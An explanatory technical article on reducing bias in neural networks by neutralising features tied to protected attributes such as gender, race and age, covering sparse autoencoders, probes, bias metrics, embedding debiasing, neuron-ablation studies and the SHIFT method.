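# Reducing bias in neural networks by neutralising features linked to a protected attribute

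## What feature neutralisation is and what it tries to fix

Feature neutralisation is a way to reduce bias in a trained neural network by editing the numbers the network computes internally. Practitioners first look for the parts of those numbers that carry a protected attribute, a property of a person such as gender, race or age that should not influence the output, or should do so only in permitted ways. They then replace those parts with values that do not depend on the person's group, often averages over the groups. The network's weights and input can stay unchanged.

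In an invented example, an employer uses a language model to score job applicants from 0 to 10. Two applicants send in the same resume, except that one is named Anna Keller and the other Peter Keller. The model isn't given either person's gender, but names correlate with gender in its training text, and one number in its middle layers is 4.0 for Anna and 0.2 for Peter. Later layers use that number along with thousands of others, and the final scores are 6.9 for Anna and 7.2 for Peter. An internal edit sets the number to 2.1, halfway between the two values, for every applicant before the later layers use it. If the name affected the score only through that number, the two scores are now equal. Usually the name also affects the score in other ways, and these cause most of the method's difficulty.

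### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input. At one layer they form a list $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is often several thousand in a language model. We can picture this list as a point in a space with $d$ axes. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length one, and the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the activation extends along it. A feature is a unit (one of the $d$ numbers) or a direction that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Anna's 4.0 was the value of a feature for female names.

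Single units are the obvious place to look for features, and they are often disappointing. The same unit may respond to female names, to French text and to recipes, apparently because networks store more properties than they have units and so let them overlap. Fixing such a unit at a constant value would disturb everything else it carries. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to pull the overlapping properties apart. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list $z$ of feature values, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

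$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each $d_j$ is a column of the matrix $W_d$, that is, a direction in the original space, and the whole set of columns is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

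The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that nearly all of the $z_j$ are zero for any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. The objective does not include gender or any other property that a person would care about, so researchers have to check after training whether the dictionary contains a usable gender feature.

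If it does contain one, changing that feature's value $z_j$ to a constant $c$ moves the rebuilt activation by $(c - z_j)\,d_j$ and leaves every other feature value unchanged. The rebuild is never perfect, and the reconstruction error $h - \hat{h}$ is one of the drawbacks of this method.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers test whether activations carry an attribute by training a probe on them, which is a small, usually linear classifier. A linear probe computes $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$ and predicts, for example, "female" when $s$ is high. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on one set of people and test the probe on another, because with thousands of numbers per person a probe can easily memorise its training set.

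Accuracy is a poor score for a probe when the groups differ in size. If nine applicants in ten are men, a probe that always answers "male" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. AUROC avoids this. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^{+} = s^{-}) .$$

Suppose the probe gives two women scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two men scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The woman scores higher in three of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

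A high AUROC shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. An AUROC of 0.5 from a linear probe rules out only a linear rule, so a more flexible probe might still succeed.

### Why deleting the attribute from the input is not enough

Deleting the name from a resume before a model receives it avoids editing the model's internals, but the remaining wording can still reveal the applicant's gender. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes a study of this problem published in *PNAS* in November 2026. The researchers had six language models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, write 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 per model and occupation. They varied the applicant's gender and held the other conditions fixed. Then they removed names, pronouns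 and other direct references to gender and trained a separate classifier on the remaining wording. It identified the intended gender with 81% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The wording of the resumes contained many clues to gender. The models more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties in women's resumes. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes a related pattern in ChatGPT, which made hypothetical women younger and less experienced than men when it wrote their resumes. Removing the name from such a resume would leave the shorter career history in place.

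Models wrote these resumes for an assigned gender, and they may be more stereotyped than what people write about themselves, so the 81% is not an estimate of how well software can guess a real applicant's gender. But gender has also been hard to remove from resumes in other work. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), a simple classifier on weighted word counts still reached an AUROC of 0.75 after names, gender-indicating words and hobbies were removed. BigBird, a language model built for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same text. Removing a further 10,000 top-ranked terms lowered BigBird's score only to 0.72, and presumably also removed much that a recruiter would want to know. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers also infer gender from implicit signals in resumes, which would explain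 why anonymising them sometimes fails to help.

Instructions worked little better than deletion in the *PNAS* experiments. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Women's scores rose by more than 20% when the models were asked to favour women, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School and commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

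So there is a reason to look inside the network, though none of this is evidence that an internal edit succeeds where simpler remedies fail. If the network combines the scattered cues (the name, the hobbies, the helpful tone) into one feature for gender and uses that feature to set the score, a single edit can deal with all of them, including those nobody thought to delete. But if a helpful tone lowers the score directly, neutralising the gender feature leaves that penalty in place. The *PNAS* researchers found both sorts of effect in the models' behaviour. The models scored an identical resume differently when only the stated gender changed, and the wording they had chosen for women and men also affected the scores. Editing a gender feature is a plausible remedy for the first effect. It may do little for the second, and whether it should is debatable, since the employer also wants the resume's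 content assessed.

### Measuring bias

Whether an edit has reduced bias depends on the measure, and four families of measures recur in this work.

The gap in selection rates compares how often the model says yes to each group:

$$\Delta_{\text{sel}} = P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid \text{woman}) - P(\hat{y} = 1 \mid \text{man}) ,$$

where $\hat{y} = 1$ means that the applicant passes. In the *PNAS* study's hiring simulation, women passed the first screen 4.8 percentage points less often than men in occupations where women hold under 10% of jobs. The measure is easy to compute and easy to fool. A model that rejects everyone has a selection rate of zero for both groups, hence a gap of zero, and counts as perfectly equal. A model that picks applicants at random also does well. This matters a great deal for internal edits, because an edit that wrecks the model can close the gap in just this way. A selection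 gap without an accuracy figure beside it is close to worthless as evidence.

Counterfactual pairs give a more direct test of whether the attribute itself changes the output. Each pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the attribute, such as Anna's and Peter's resumes, and the measure averages the difference in score over $n$ pairs:

$$\Delta_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s(x_i^{F}) - s(x_i^{M}) \right] .$$

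*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies a version of this design to race. It uses four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. Each pair has one candidate with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, had 22 models choose between two different resumes for the same profession, one under a male first name and one under a female first name, and then presented the pair again with the names swapped. The swap gives each gender the better resume once, in case one is stronger than the other.

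The signed average can hide biases that run in opposite directions. In the *PNAS* study, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in the occupations with the fewest women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where women hold more than 80% of jobs. Across all occupations, the two differences nearly cancelled. Carrasco Farré concluded that an AI system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, and he wants audits to examine each occupation separately. Averaging the absolute differences $|s(x_i^{F}) - s(x_i^{M})|$ also prevents the cancelling, but it counts random variation in the scores as bias, so it needs a baseline from repeated runs on identical inputs. The results also depend on how the pair signals gender. When the researchers used names instead of stating gender explicitly, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations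 with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency.

Worst-group accuracy needs correct answers to compare with. It splits the test set by attribute $a$ and task label $y$, the thing the model is supposed to predict, and reports the lowest accuracy among the resulting groups:

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{a,\,y} P(\hat{y} = y \mid a, y) .$$

A model that predicts professions from biographies might correctly classify all of 460 male engineers and 460 female nurses, but only half of the 40 female engineers and half of the 40 male nurses. Its overall accuracy would be 96% and its worst-group accuracy 50%. The model that rejects everyone would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, as it should, because it is wrong about every qualified woman and every qualified man.

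Image retrieval calls for something different, since a search returns a ranking and there may be no single right answer. Vision-language models rank images by how closely they match a written query, and the usual concern is that a query like "a photo of a doctor" brings up mostly men. Let $p_k(a)$ be the share of group $a$ among the top $k$ images and $q(a)$ the share one wants to see. Then

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k = \max_a \ln \frac{p_k(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p_k(a) \ln \frac{p_k(a)}{q(a)} .$$

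MaxSkew measures only the most over-represented group, while the KL divergence averages the same logarithm over all groups, weighted by their shares in the results. If 80 of the top 100 images show men and the target is half and half, MaxSkew is $\ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$ and the KL divergence is about 0.19. Both are zero when the results match the target exactly. The choice of target is contestable, and the same ranking can score quite differently depending on whether the target is equal shares or the shares in the whole image collection. A random ranking of a balanced collection would also score close to zero on both measures, so they need a check on search quality, just as selection gaps need an accuracy figure.

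### Where the idea comes from

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced the word "neutralize" to this literature in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They worked on word embeddings, which are simpler than modern networks. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Theirs was trained on Google News and had 300 numbers per word. Differences between these vectors capture relations between words, so *man* minus *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, but also to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*. The researchers generated 150 she–he analogies from the embedding and showed each to ten US crowd workers. For 29 of the analogies, at least half of the workers said the analogy was stereotyped.

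To remove this, they first needed a direction for gender. One pair of words is unreliable because words can have other meanings (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation), so they took the differences for ten pairs, such as *she*–*he* and *daughter*–*son*, and found that a single direction $g$ accounted for most of the variation among them. The gender component of a word vector $w$ is $w_B = (w \cdot g)\,g$.

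The neutralize step applies to words that ought to have no gender, such as *nurse* or *babysit*. It subtracts the gender part and rescales the rest to length one:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - w_B}{\|w - w_B\|} .$$

The equalize step applies to sets of words that should differ in gender and nothing else, such as {*grandmother*, *grandfather*}. Let $\mu$ be the average of the vectors in the set, $\mu_B$ its gender part and $\nu = \mu - \mu_B$ what remains. Each word in the set becomes

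$$w \leftarrow \nu + \sqrt{1 - \|\nu\|^2}\; \frac{w_B - \mu_B}{\|w_B - \mu_B\|} .$$

All the words in the set now share the same non-gender part $\nu$, and the two words in a pair lie at equal distances on either side of zero along $g$. To take made-up numbers, if *male* lies at 0.1 along $g$, *female* lies at 0.5, and $\nu$ has length 0.8, the two words move to −0.6 and 0.6. After both steps, *babysit* is equally close to *grandfather* and *grandmother*.

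That formula uses centring because zero along a gender direction is not necessarily the midpoint between the groups. In the Google News table, for example, both *male* and *female* lie on the female side of zero. This is one reason why later methods often replace a value with an average instead of deleting it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that the edit can erase real distinctions between words. Equalizing *grandfather* and *grandmother*, for example, removes the distinction that English speakers grandfather a regulation but never grandmother one. They therefore also offered a softer version with an adjustable balance between removing bias and keeping the original geometry. They left words such as *mother* out of the neutralize step because gender is part of their meaning, so someone has to list which words to exclude.

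They also found bias between words that are both supposed to be neutral. *Receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*, and by their measure the gender direction accounted for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. However, that measure defines gender as whatever lies along $g$, so removing $g$ brings it to zero by construction. Later work found that embeddings edited this way still encode gender. In *Degendering Resumes*, for instance, replacing ordinary embeddings with debiased ones lowered a gender classifier's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.67.

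Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) had a different worry, that the gender direction also contains other meaning. In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, they used a method closer to current practice. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, without the sparsity term, whose internal code has one part for gender and one for everything else. For a word like *doctor*, they generated a counterfactual by flipping the gender part, decoded both versions, and took the midpoint as the neutral vector. Their comparisons also suggest that the 2016 method works poorly in other languages. On a test of choosing which of several word pairs best matches the *he*–*she* relation, neutralizing and equalizing raised the share of correct, definitional choices from 80% to 88% for English embeddings, but lowered it from 71% to 42% for Spanish and from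 80% to 41% for one of the two Korean test sets.

A word embedding needs editing only once, because each word has one vector. In a language model or an image encoder the activation depends on the whole input, so the edit has to run, or be built into the weights, for every resume and every photograph. The work then goes roughly in this order:

1. Decide what to remove: all trace of the attribute, or only its influence on the output.
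2. Find the features or directions that carry it, in a sparse autoencoder or in the activations themselves.
3. Choose the value that replaces them, such as zero, an overall mean or a mean of the group averages.
4. Measure what the edit costs in reconstruction, in other meaning and in accuracy on the task.
5. Test whether the attribute is gone, using probes of more than one kind, and pay particular attention to cases where attribute and task label go together.
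6. Check the model's decisions on realistic inputs, with bias measures chosen before the edit.

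## Deciding whether to remove the attribute or only its influence

An employer who wants to remove gender from a resume-scoring model could have one of three aims. The first is to make it impossible to work out an applicant's gender from the model's activations. The second is to stop the score from depending on gender, even if the activations still contain it. The third is to let the score depend on gender only where gender is relevant. An edit can achieve one of these aims and fail badly at another, so the employer has to choose one before searching for features.

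### Which aim fits which case

Removing the attribute altogether makes sense when other people will receive the activations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, discuss hospitals that share embeddings instead of medical images. An embedding is the list of numbers an image encoder computes for a whole image, and recipients can train their own small models on it. In their example, a hospital releases embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. The embeddings also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment that should stay private. The hospital can't control what the recipients train, so it gains little by making one model ignore the tube. It has to remove the information before release. However, He and colleagues also prove that some versions of this aim conflict when the attribute and task label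 are correlated.

Hiring is different, because the employer sees only the score. If Anna and Peter get the same score for the same resume, it does no harm that a middle layer still represents their gender. It may even be useful, say if the same model later writes to a referee about Anna and has to get "she" right. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, put this aim into a formula. For a task $T$ and a feature $f$, the indirect effect is

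$$\mathrm{IE}(T, f) = \log p(y_T \mid f) - \log p(y_T \mid \mathrm{do}(f = 0)) ,$$

where $y_T$ is the first token (word or piece of a word) of the model's answer and $\mathrm{do}(f=0)$ means that the researcher sets the feature to zero and lets the rest of the network run. They want this effect to be zero in tasks where the feature is irrelevant and to stay above or below zero in tasks where it is relevant.

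A model should keep using a protected attribute that is relevant to its decision, such as age in some diagnoses. Glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes far more common with age, so a doctor who refused to consider age would be worse at diagnosing it. Religion can also be relevant under US law. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes test questions based on that law, under which a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may forbid a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab.

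Their benchmark has 16,000 questions. Half of them call for a distinction between groups and half for equal treatment. Let $N$ be the number of questions that call for a distinction, $A$ the number of these on which the model picks the right group, and $F$ the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks a group. Then

$$\mathrm{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + F} .$$

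A model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on DiffAware, and one that always distinguishes between them scores poorly on CtxtAware. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on two popular older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either new measure. The older benchmarks did not reveal this weakness because a model could solve 32 of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed by ignoring groups entirely.

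Asking models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's factual questions because a model may fail them through ignorance. That is a fair objection to the raw scores, but ignorance can't explain the reversals, since the same models had answered correctly before they were asked to be unbiased.

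### When recognition disappears along with the bias

The most extreme example is *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025), which looked for the neurons that carry gender stereotypes in GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and switched them off. To check the effect, the researchers gave the model short biographies and compared the total probability of masculine words coming next with that of feminine words. They took the larger total as the model's guess at the person's gender.

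Before the edit, accuracy was 98.37% for men and 95.08% for women. Switching off 11 "female" neurons reduced it to 96.52% for men and 2.90% for women. Switching off a single neuron was enough to reduce accuracy for women to 13.93%. Switching off 11 "male" neurons reduced accuracy to 5.00% for men and raised it to 99.21% for women.

Turning off the 11 female neurons brought the model's stereotype score close to the ideal, but it also made the model treat almost every woman's biography as a man's. On 561 sentence pairs from IndiBias, a test of stereotypes in the Indian context, the original model preferred the stereotyped sentence 61.3% of the time, and the edited model did so 50.1% of the time. The ideal is 50%, which a model choosing sentences at random would also score. Kavuri and colleagues wanted to show that they had found neurons for gender, and the errors on women's biographies are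 good evidence of that, but they are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the edited model.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested this problem in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Their prompts separate stereotyped gender ("The nurse is nice, isn't she") from factual gender ("The sister is nice, isn't she"). They selected neurons using only the stereotyped prompts, then ablated them by setting them to zero. In Llama, ablating 50 neurons lowered the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 67.7% to 47.0%, with most of the difference going to neutral words. It also lowered the probability of the correct factual answer from 91.5% to 79.9%. In about one in ten factual prompts, a wrong or neutral word became more probable than the correct one, which had never happened before the ablation. A benchmark that contains only stereotypes would show an improvement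 and would not detect the loss of factual accuracy. Veloso and Schütze conclude that neuron ablation is an unreliable way to remove bias.

A model can also become more biased when it stops recognising the protected attribute. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. When asked openly whether it agreed with racial stereotypes, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before alignment and 8.1% after. But when asked to pair the words *black* and *white* with words such as *wallet* and *revolver*, it paired *black* with the negative word 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral.

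Measurements inside the smaller 8B model suggested that the aligned version represents the two words as colours, so any restraint it has learned about race is not triggered. Replacing these activations with ones from a text plainly about race lowered the biased share in that model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Some of the original effect may be colour symbolism rather than racial bias, since *black* is ambiguous in the prompts. But the result suggests that a model with less information about race in its activations will not necessarily treat races more equally.

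Adjusting the strength of an edit can sometimes reduce bias while preserving a model's ability to recognise the attribute. In *GGSS* (2026), a study of vision-language models, the strength that minimised bias also left the models much less able to report the targeted attribute from close-ups of faces. A moderate strength kept that ability and much of the reduction in bias.

### Can bias fall while recognition survives?

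Shan and Mueller provide the most detailed evidence that it can. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, lists of eight names or occupations to label in five tasks. In two tasks, the model had to assign a race or a gender to a name, to test recognition. In two more, it had to assign a race or a gender to an occupation such as nurse or engineer, where any consistent answer is a stereotype. In the fifth, it had to assign an education level to an occupation, where there is a real connection. They used 400 names, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders, and 41 occupations.

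They chose features from sparse autoencoders in two ways (the scoring comes in the next section). Attribution picks features that strongly affect the probability of the model's answer. Correlation picks features that tend to be active when a given group label applies. With each method, they set the top 100 features per layer to zero. They measured recognition as accuracy on names, and bias as the KL divergence between the distribution of labels the model gave an occupation and an even split, averaged over occupations.

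| Attribute | Task used to select features | Selection | Accuracy on names | Occupation bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no edit | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race | names | attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race | names | correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race | occupations | attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race | occupations | correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| Gender | no edit | – | 87.3% | 0.686 |
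| Gender | names | attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender | names | correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Gender | occupations | attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |
| Gender | occupations | correlation | 87.6% | 0.690 |

The best edit for race lowered bias by 34% and recognition by two percentage points. Of the two correlation-based edits for race, one raised bias by 24%, and the other lowered recognition by almost 14 points and still raised bias. For gender, every edit preserved recognition, but none lowered bias by more than 6%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and recognition rest on separate mechanisms. The race results offer some support for this, but the gender results are weak evidence because an edit that changes little also damages little. Veloso and Schütze's smallest edit to Llama also had small effects, with changes to 10 neurons lowering stereotyped answers by 4 points and factual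 ones by 1.4.

The results for education were the opposite. The KL divergence was measured against US labour statistics rather than an even split. Attribution raised the divergence by 75.5% because the model defaulted to the most common answer, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". For example, it had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%, but now it gave them a bachelor's every time. Correlation lowered the divergence by 30.7%, but I would not count all of that reduction as an improvement in the model's knowledge.

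It also changed lawyers' education from always a doctorate to a bachelor's degree 29% of the time, although US lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate.

The edits had other side effects:

- Attribution raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output text is under another language model, by 30% on average and by 70.5% for features selected on gender and occupations. The best race edit raised it by only 3.4%.
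- The average hid opposite changes. Race bias fell sharply for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors, carpenters and counsellors. Something similar happened in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), where averaging out four components of an image model reduced gender bias in 11 of 19 biased classes and increased it in seven.
- Edits for one attribute affected others. Attribution features for gender and occupations raised the education divergence from 1.692 to 2.266.
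- When the prompt asked for the label before the name or occupation, every race edit raised racial bias and also lowered accuracy on names.

The strongest attribution features responded to dates, numbers, technical terms and code, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formal language, which the model associates with competence, which it in turn associates with race and gender. The features might also be for handling lists and labels, which would fit both the rise in perplexity and the dependence on word order.

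Winogender uses more natural text to test whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, and 240 of its 720 sentences pair an occupation with the gender less common in it. Neutralising the features selected by attribution raised accuracy on those sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. The other selection methods did nearly as well, including correlation, which had slightly worsened gender bias in the occupation task. These results therefore give little guidance on which features to choose.

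### Separating a shortcut from biology

In medicine it can be hard to know whether a model's use of an attribute is a fault at all. Suppose that erasing age from a model's activations makes it worse at detecting glaucoma. The model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which is a shortcut and puts healthy older patients at risk of a false alarm. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the optic disc in similar ways, so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the second case an overlap and proposes a test to tell the two apart:

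1. Take the activations for each image and find two directions in them: the difference between the averages for men and women, and the difference between the averages for patients over and under 60.
2. Remove both directions, retrain a simple disease classifier, and record the change in AUROC, $\Delta$. A negative value means that the erasure did harm.
3. Give each patient the age and sex of another patient at random, build two directions from these false labels in the same way, and erase those instead. Many repetitions give a null distribution, the range of losses to expect from removing two directions that have nothing to do with the patients' real age and sex.
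4. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Repeat the erasure and the shuffling on these pairs alone.
5. Subtract the average shuffled loss from the real loss on the matched pairs:

$$E = \Delta_{M} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_{M}^{(k)} ,$$

where $M$ marks the matched pairs and $K = 20$ is the number of shuffles. Sharma averages $E$ over 20 different random matchings.

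Matching distinguishes a shortcut from an overlap. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis among the matched pairs, so a shortcut no longer helps and $E$ should be close to zero. An overlap is in the images themselves, so erasure should still hurt performance and $E$ should be negative. Shuffling alone could not distinguish the two, because both make the real loss larger than the shuffled one, but it helps prevent false alarms. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasure lowered AUROC by 0.023 even after age matching, but erasing shuffled labels lowered it by 0.024, so the drop is not evidence of a substantial overlap.

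Sharma applied the test to six image models in 12 settings. Three models detected glaucoma in each of two collections of eye photographs, and three detected each of two conditions in chest X-rays. Before matching, erasure lowered AUROC in all 12 settings, by up to 0.09 in PAPILA, a small glaucoma collection. After matching, no excess loss was larger than 0.005, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. Sharma therefore attributes all 12 losses to shortcuts. Matching on age alone would have changed this conclusion in four settings, where a small loss remained until the pairs were also matched on sex. In PAPILA, only age matching was possible, with 79 pairs.

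The test can understate an overlap or report one that isn't there. When Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting diseased patients' activations along the age direction, the test detected it, but a large shift that lowered AUROC by 0.125 in all patients produced an excess of only 0.007, because the classifier recovered most of the lost signal from other, correlated directions. With one model, the test also misidentified a planted age shortcut as an overlap in three of six trials. The results are good evidence against a large overlap along these two directions, but weaker evidence against a small or scattered one.

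Age is a legitimate risk factor for glaucoma, so confirming that a classifier uses it as a shortcut does not settle whether to remove it. The healthy patients in PAPILA are younger than the glaucoma patients, so a classifier trained on this dataset learns about how the data were collected as well as about the disease. One sensible response would be to remove age from the image activations and supply it separately, with a weight that suits the clinic's own patients.

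### Questions to settle in writing before an edit

1. Who will have access to the activations? If outsiders can train their own models on them, the attribute itself has to go. If only a decision leaves the organisation, removing its influence may be enough.
2. Which outputs must not depend on the attribute, and which must? A hiring model's score belongs on the first list and the pronouns in its letters on the second, and both lists need tests.
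3. Where the attribute may count, which law, medical finding or policy allows it, and who decides doubtful cases?
4. Which related cues may still affect the output? An employer might want to ignore a helpful tone but not years of experience, even if both differ between women and men.
5. Which other attributes could explain the same effect, and do the records include them? Without data on sex, four of Sharma's shortcuts would have passed for biology.
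6. How much recognition and task accuracy may the edit cost, and how does that compare with an equally large edit to random or shuffled features?
7. For which groups, occupations and prompt formats must the improvement hold, and what result would mean abandoning the edit?
8. Who repeats the tests when the model changes? In PAPILA, further training of one model left its AUROC almost unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes.

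## Finding the features linked to the attribute

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, none of them named. Neutralising gender requires picking out a few dozen, and the choice matters a lot. Shan and Mueller compared two of the several methods in use, attribution and correlation.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest score for feature $j$ is the difference between its average values in the two groups:

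$$\Delta_j = \bar{z}_j^{F} - \bar{z}_j^{M} .$$

Finding the features linked to gender requires only a sample of texts with gender labels. Features with generally large values tend to differ more between genders, so it helps to divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation.

A probe uses the same labels. If a linear probe for gender has weights $w$, each unit of feature $j$ adds $w \cdot d_j$ to the probe's score, where $d_j$ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, multiply this weight by the difference in averages:

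$$I_j = (w \cdot d_j)\,(\bar{z}_j^{F} - \bar{z}_j^{M}) .$$

The product $I_j$ is one feature's share of the gap between women's and men's average probe scores. The rebuilt activation is a sum of features, so the $I_j$ add up to the whole gap. A feature for full stops might have a large weight by accident, but its $I_j$ is zero if full stops are equally common in both groups. When the groups differ in size, the probe should give the smaller one more weight in training, as the probes in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) do.

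Attribution estimates how much an output would change if the feature were zero. Let $m$ be any number computed from the output, such as an applicant's score. Measuring the change exactly for every feature would mean running the model tens of thousands of times per input, so researchers use the slope of $m$ instead:

$$m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z_j = 0)) - m(x) \approx -z_j \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} .$$

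One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for all features at once. In the invented hiring example, Anna's gender feature is 4.0 and each unit lowers her score by about 0.08, so switching the feature off should raise her score by about 0.32. The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the feature's present value and zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that it underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten evenly spaced points instead. Attribution requires inputs and an output to measure, but no gender labels.

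Finally, a person can judge what each feature is about from the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes more probable. This needs no labels either, but it is slow and subjective. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate each feature from 0 to 4 for its relation to gender and to several professions. On 60 features that the researchers had also rated, the model's agreement with them beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model tended to miss real connections, so the researchers counted any feature rated above 0 as related.

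### Predicting the attribute and affecting the decision

A feature can predict gender almost perfectly and have no effect on a hiring score. For example, later layers might use a feature for women's names only to write "she" in a letter. Group averages and probes would both rank this feature near the top, but switching it off would cause pronoun errors in the letters and leave every hiring score unchanged.

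The reverse also happens. A feature for gaps in employment may lower scores a great deal, so attribution ranks it highly. But if such gaps are equally common among women and men, the feature adds nothing to the difference between them. When the score is roughly linear in the features, with $\beta_j$ the change in score per unit of feature $j$, the gap between the groups is

$$\bar{s}^{F} - \bar{s}^{M} \approx \sum_j \beta_j \,(\bar{z}_j^{F} - \bar{z}_j^{M}) .$$

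A feature contributes only if both factors are non-zero. Anna's and Peter's values differ by 3.8, and $3.8 \times (-0.08)$ gives the 0.3-point difference between their scores. This is the formula of Karvonen and colleagues, with the model's decision in place of the gender probe. It probably gives a better ranking for anyone who wants to change the decision rather than hide the attribute. However, a feature's contribution does not show whether it should be removed. If employment gaps are somewhat more common among women, the employment-gap feature contributes to the difference in scores, even though it is a weak guide to gender and the employer may have a reason to consider it.

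### SHIFT

The formulas above are hard to apply when the attribute and the task label always occur together, because the same labels then mark both. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for this case. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies with labels for profession and gender.

Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier can get every one of these right by learning the profession, the gender or any mixture of the two. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that relied on gender would do badly on it. The procedure was as follows:

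1. Run each biography through a language model, average the activations over all its tokens, and train a linear classifier on the averages. The language model itself does not change.
2. Use attribution to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature, at many places in the model, affects the classifier's error on the training set. Keep the features above a threshold.
3. Read each of these features and decide whether it has to do with the profession.
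4. Set the irrelevant ones to zero whenever the model runs.
5. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the same one-sided training set with those features still off.

Step 2 left 67 features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 46 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give examples of both decisions. They cut a feature that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes "husband" and "née" more probable. They kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

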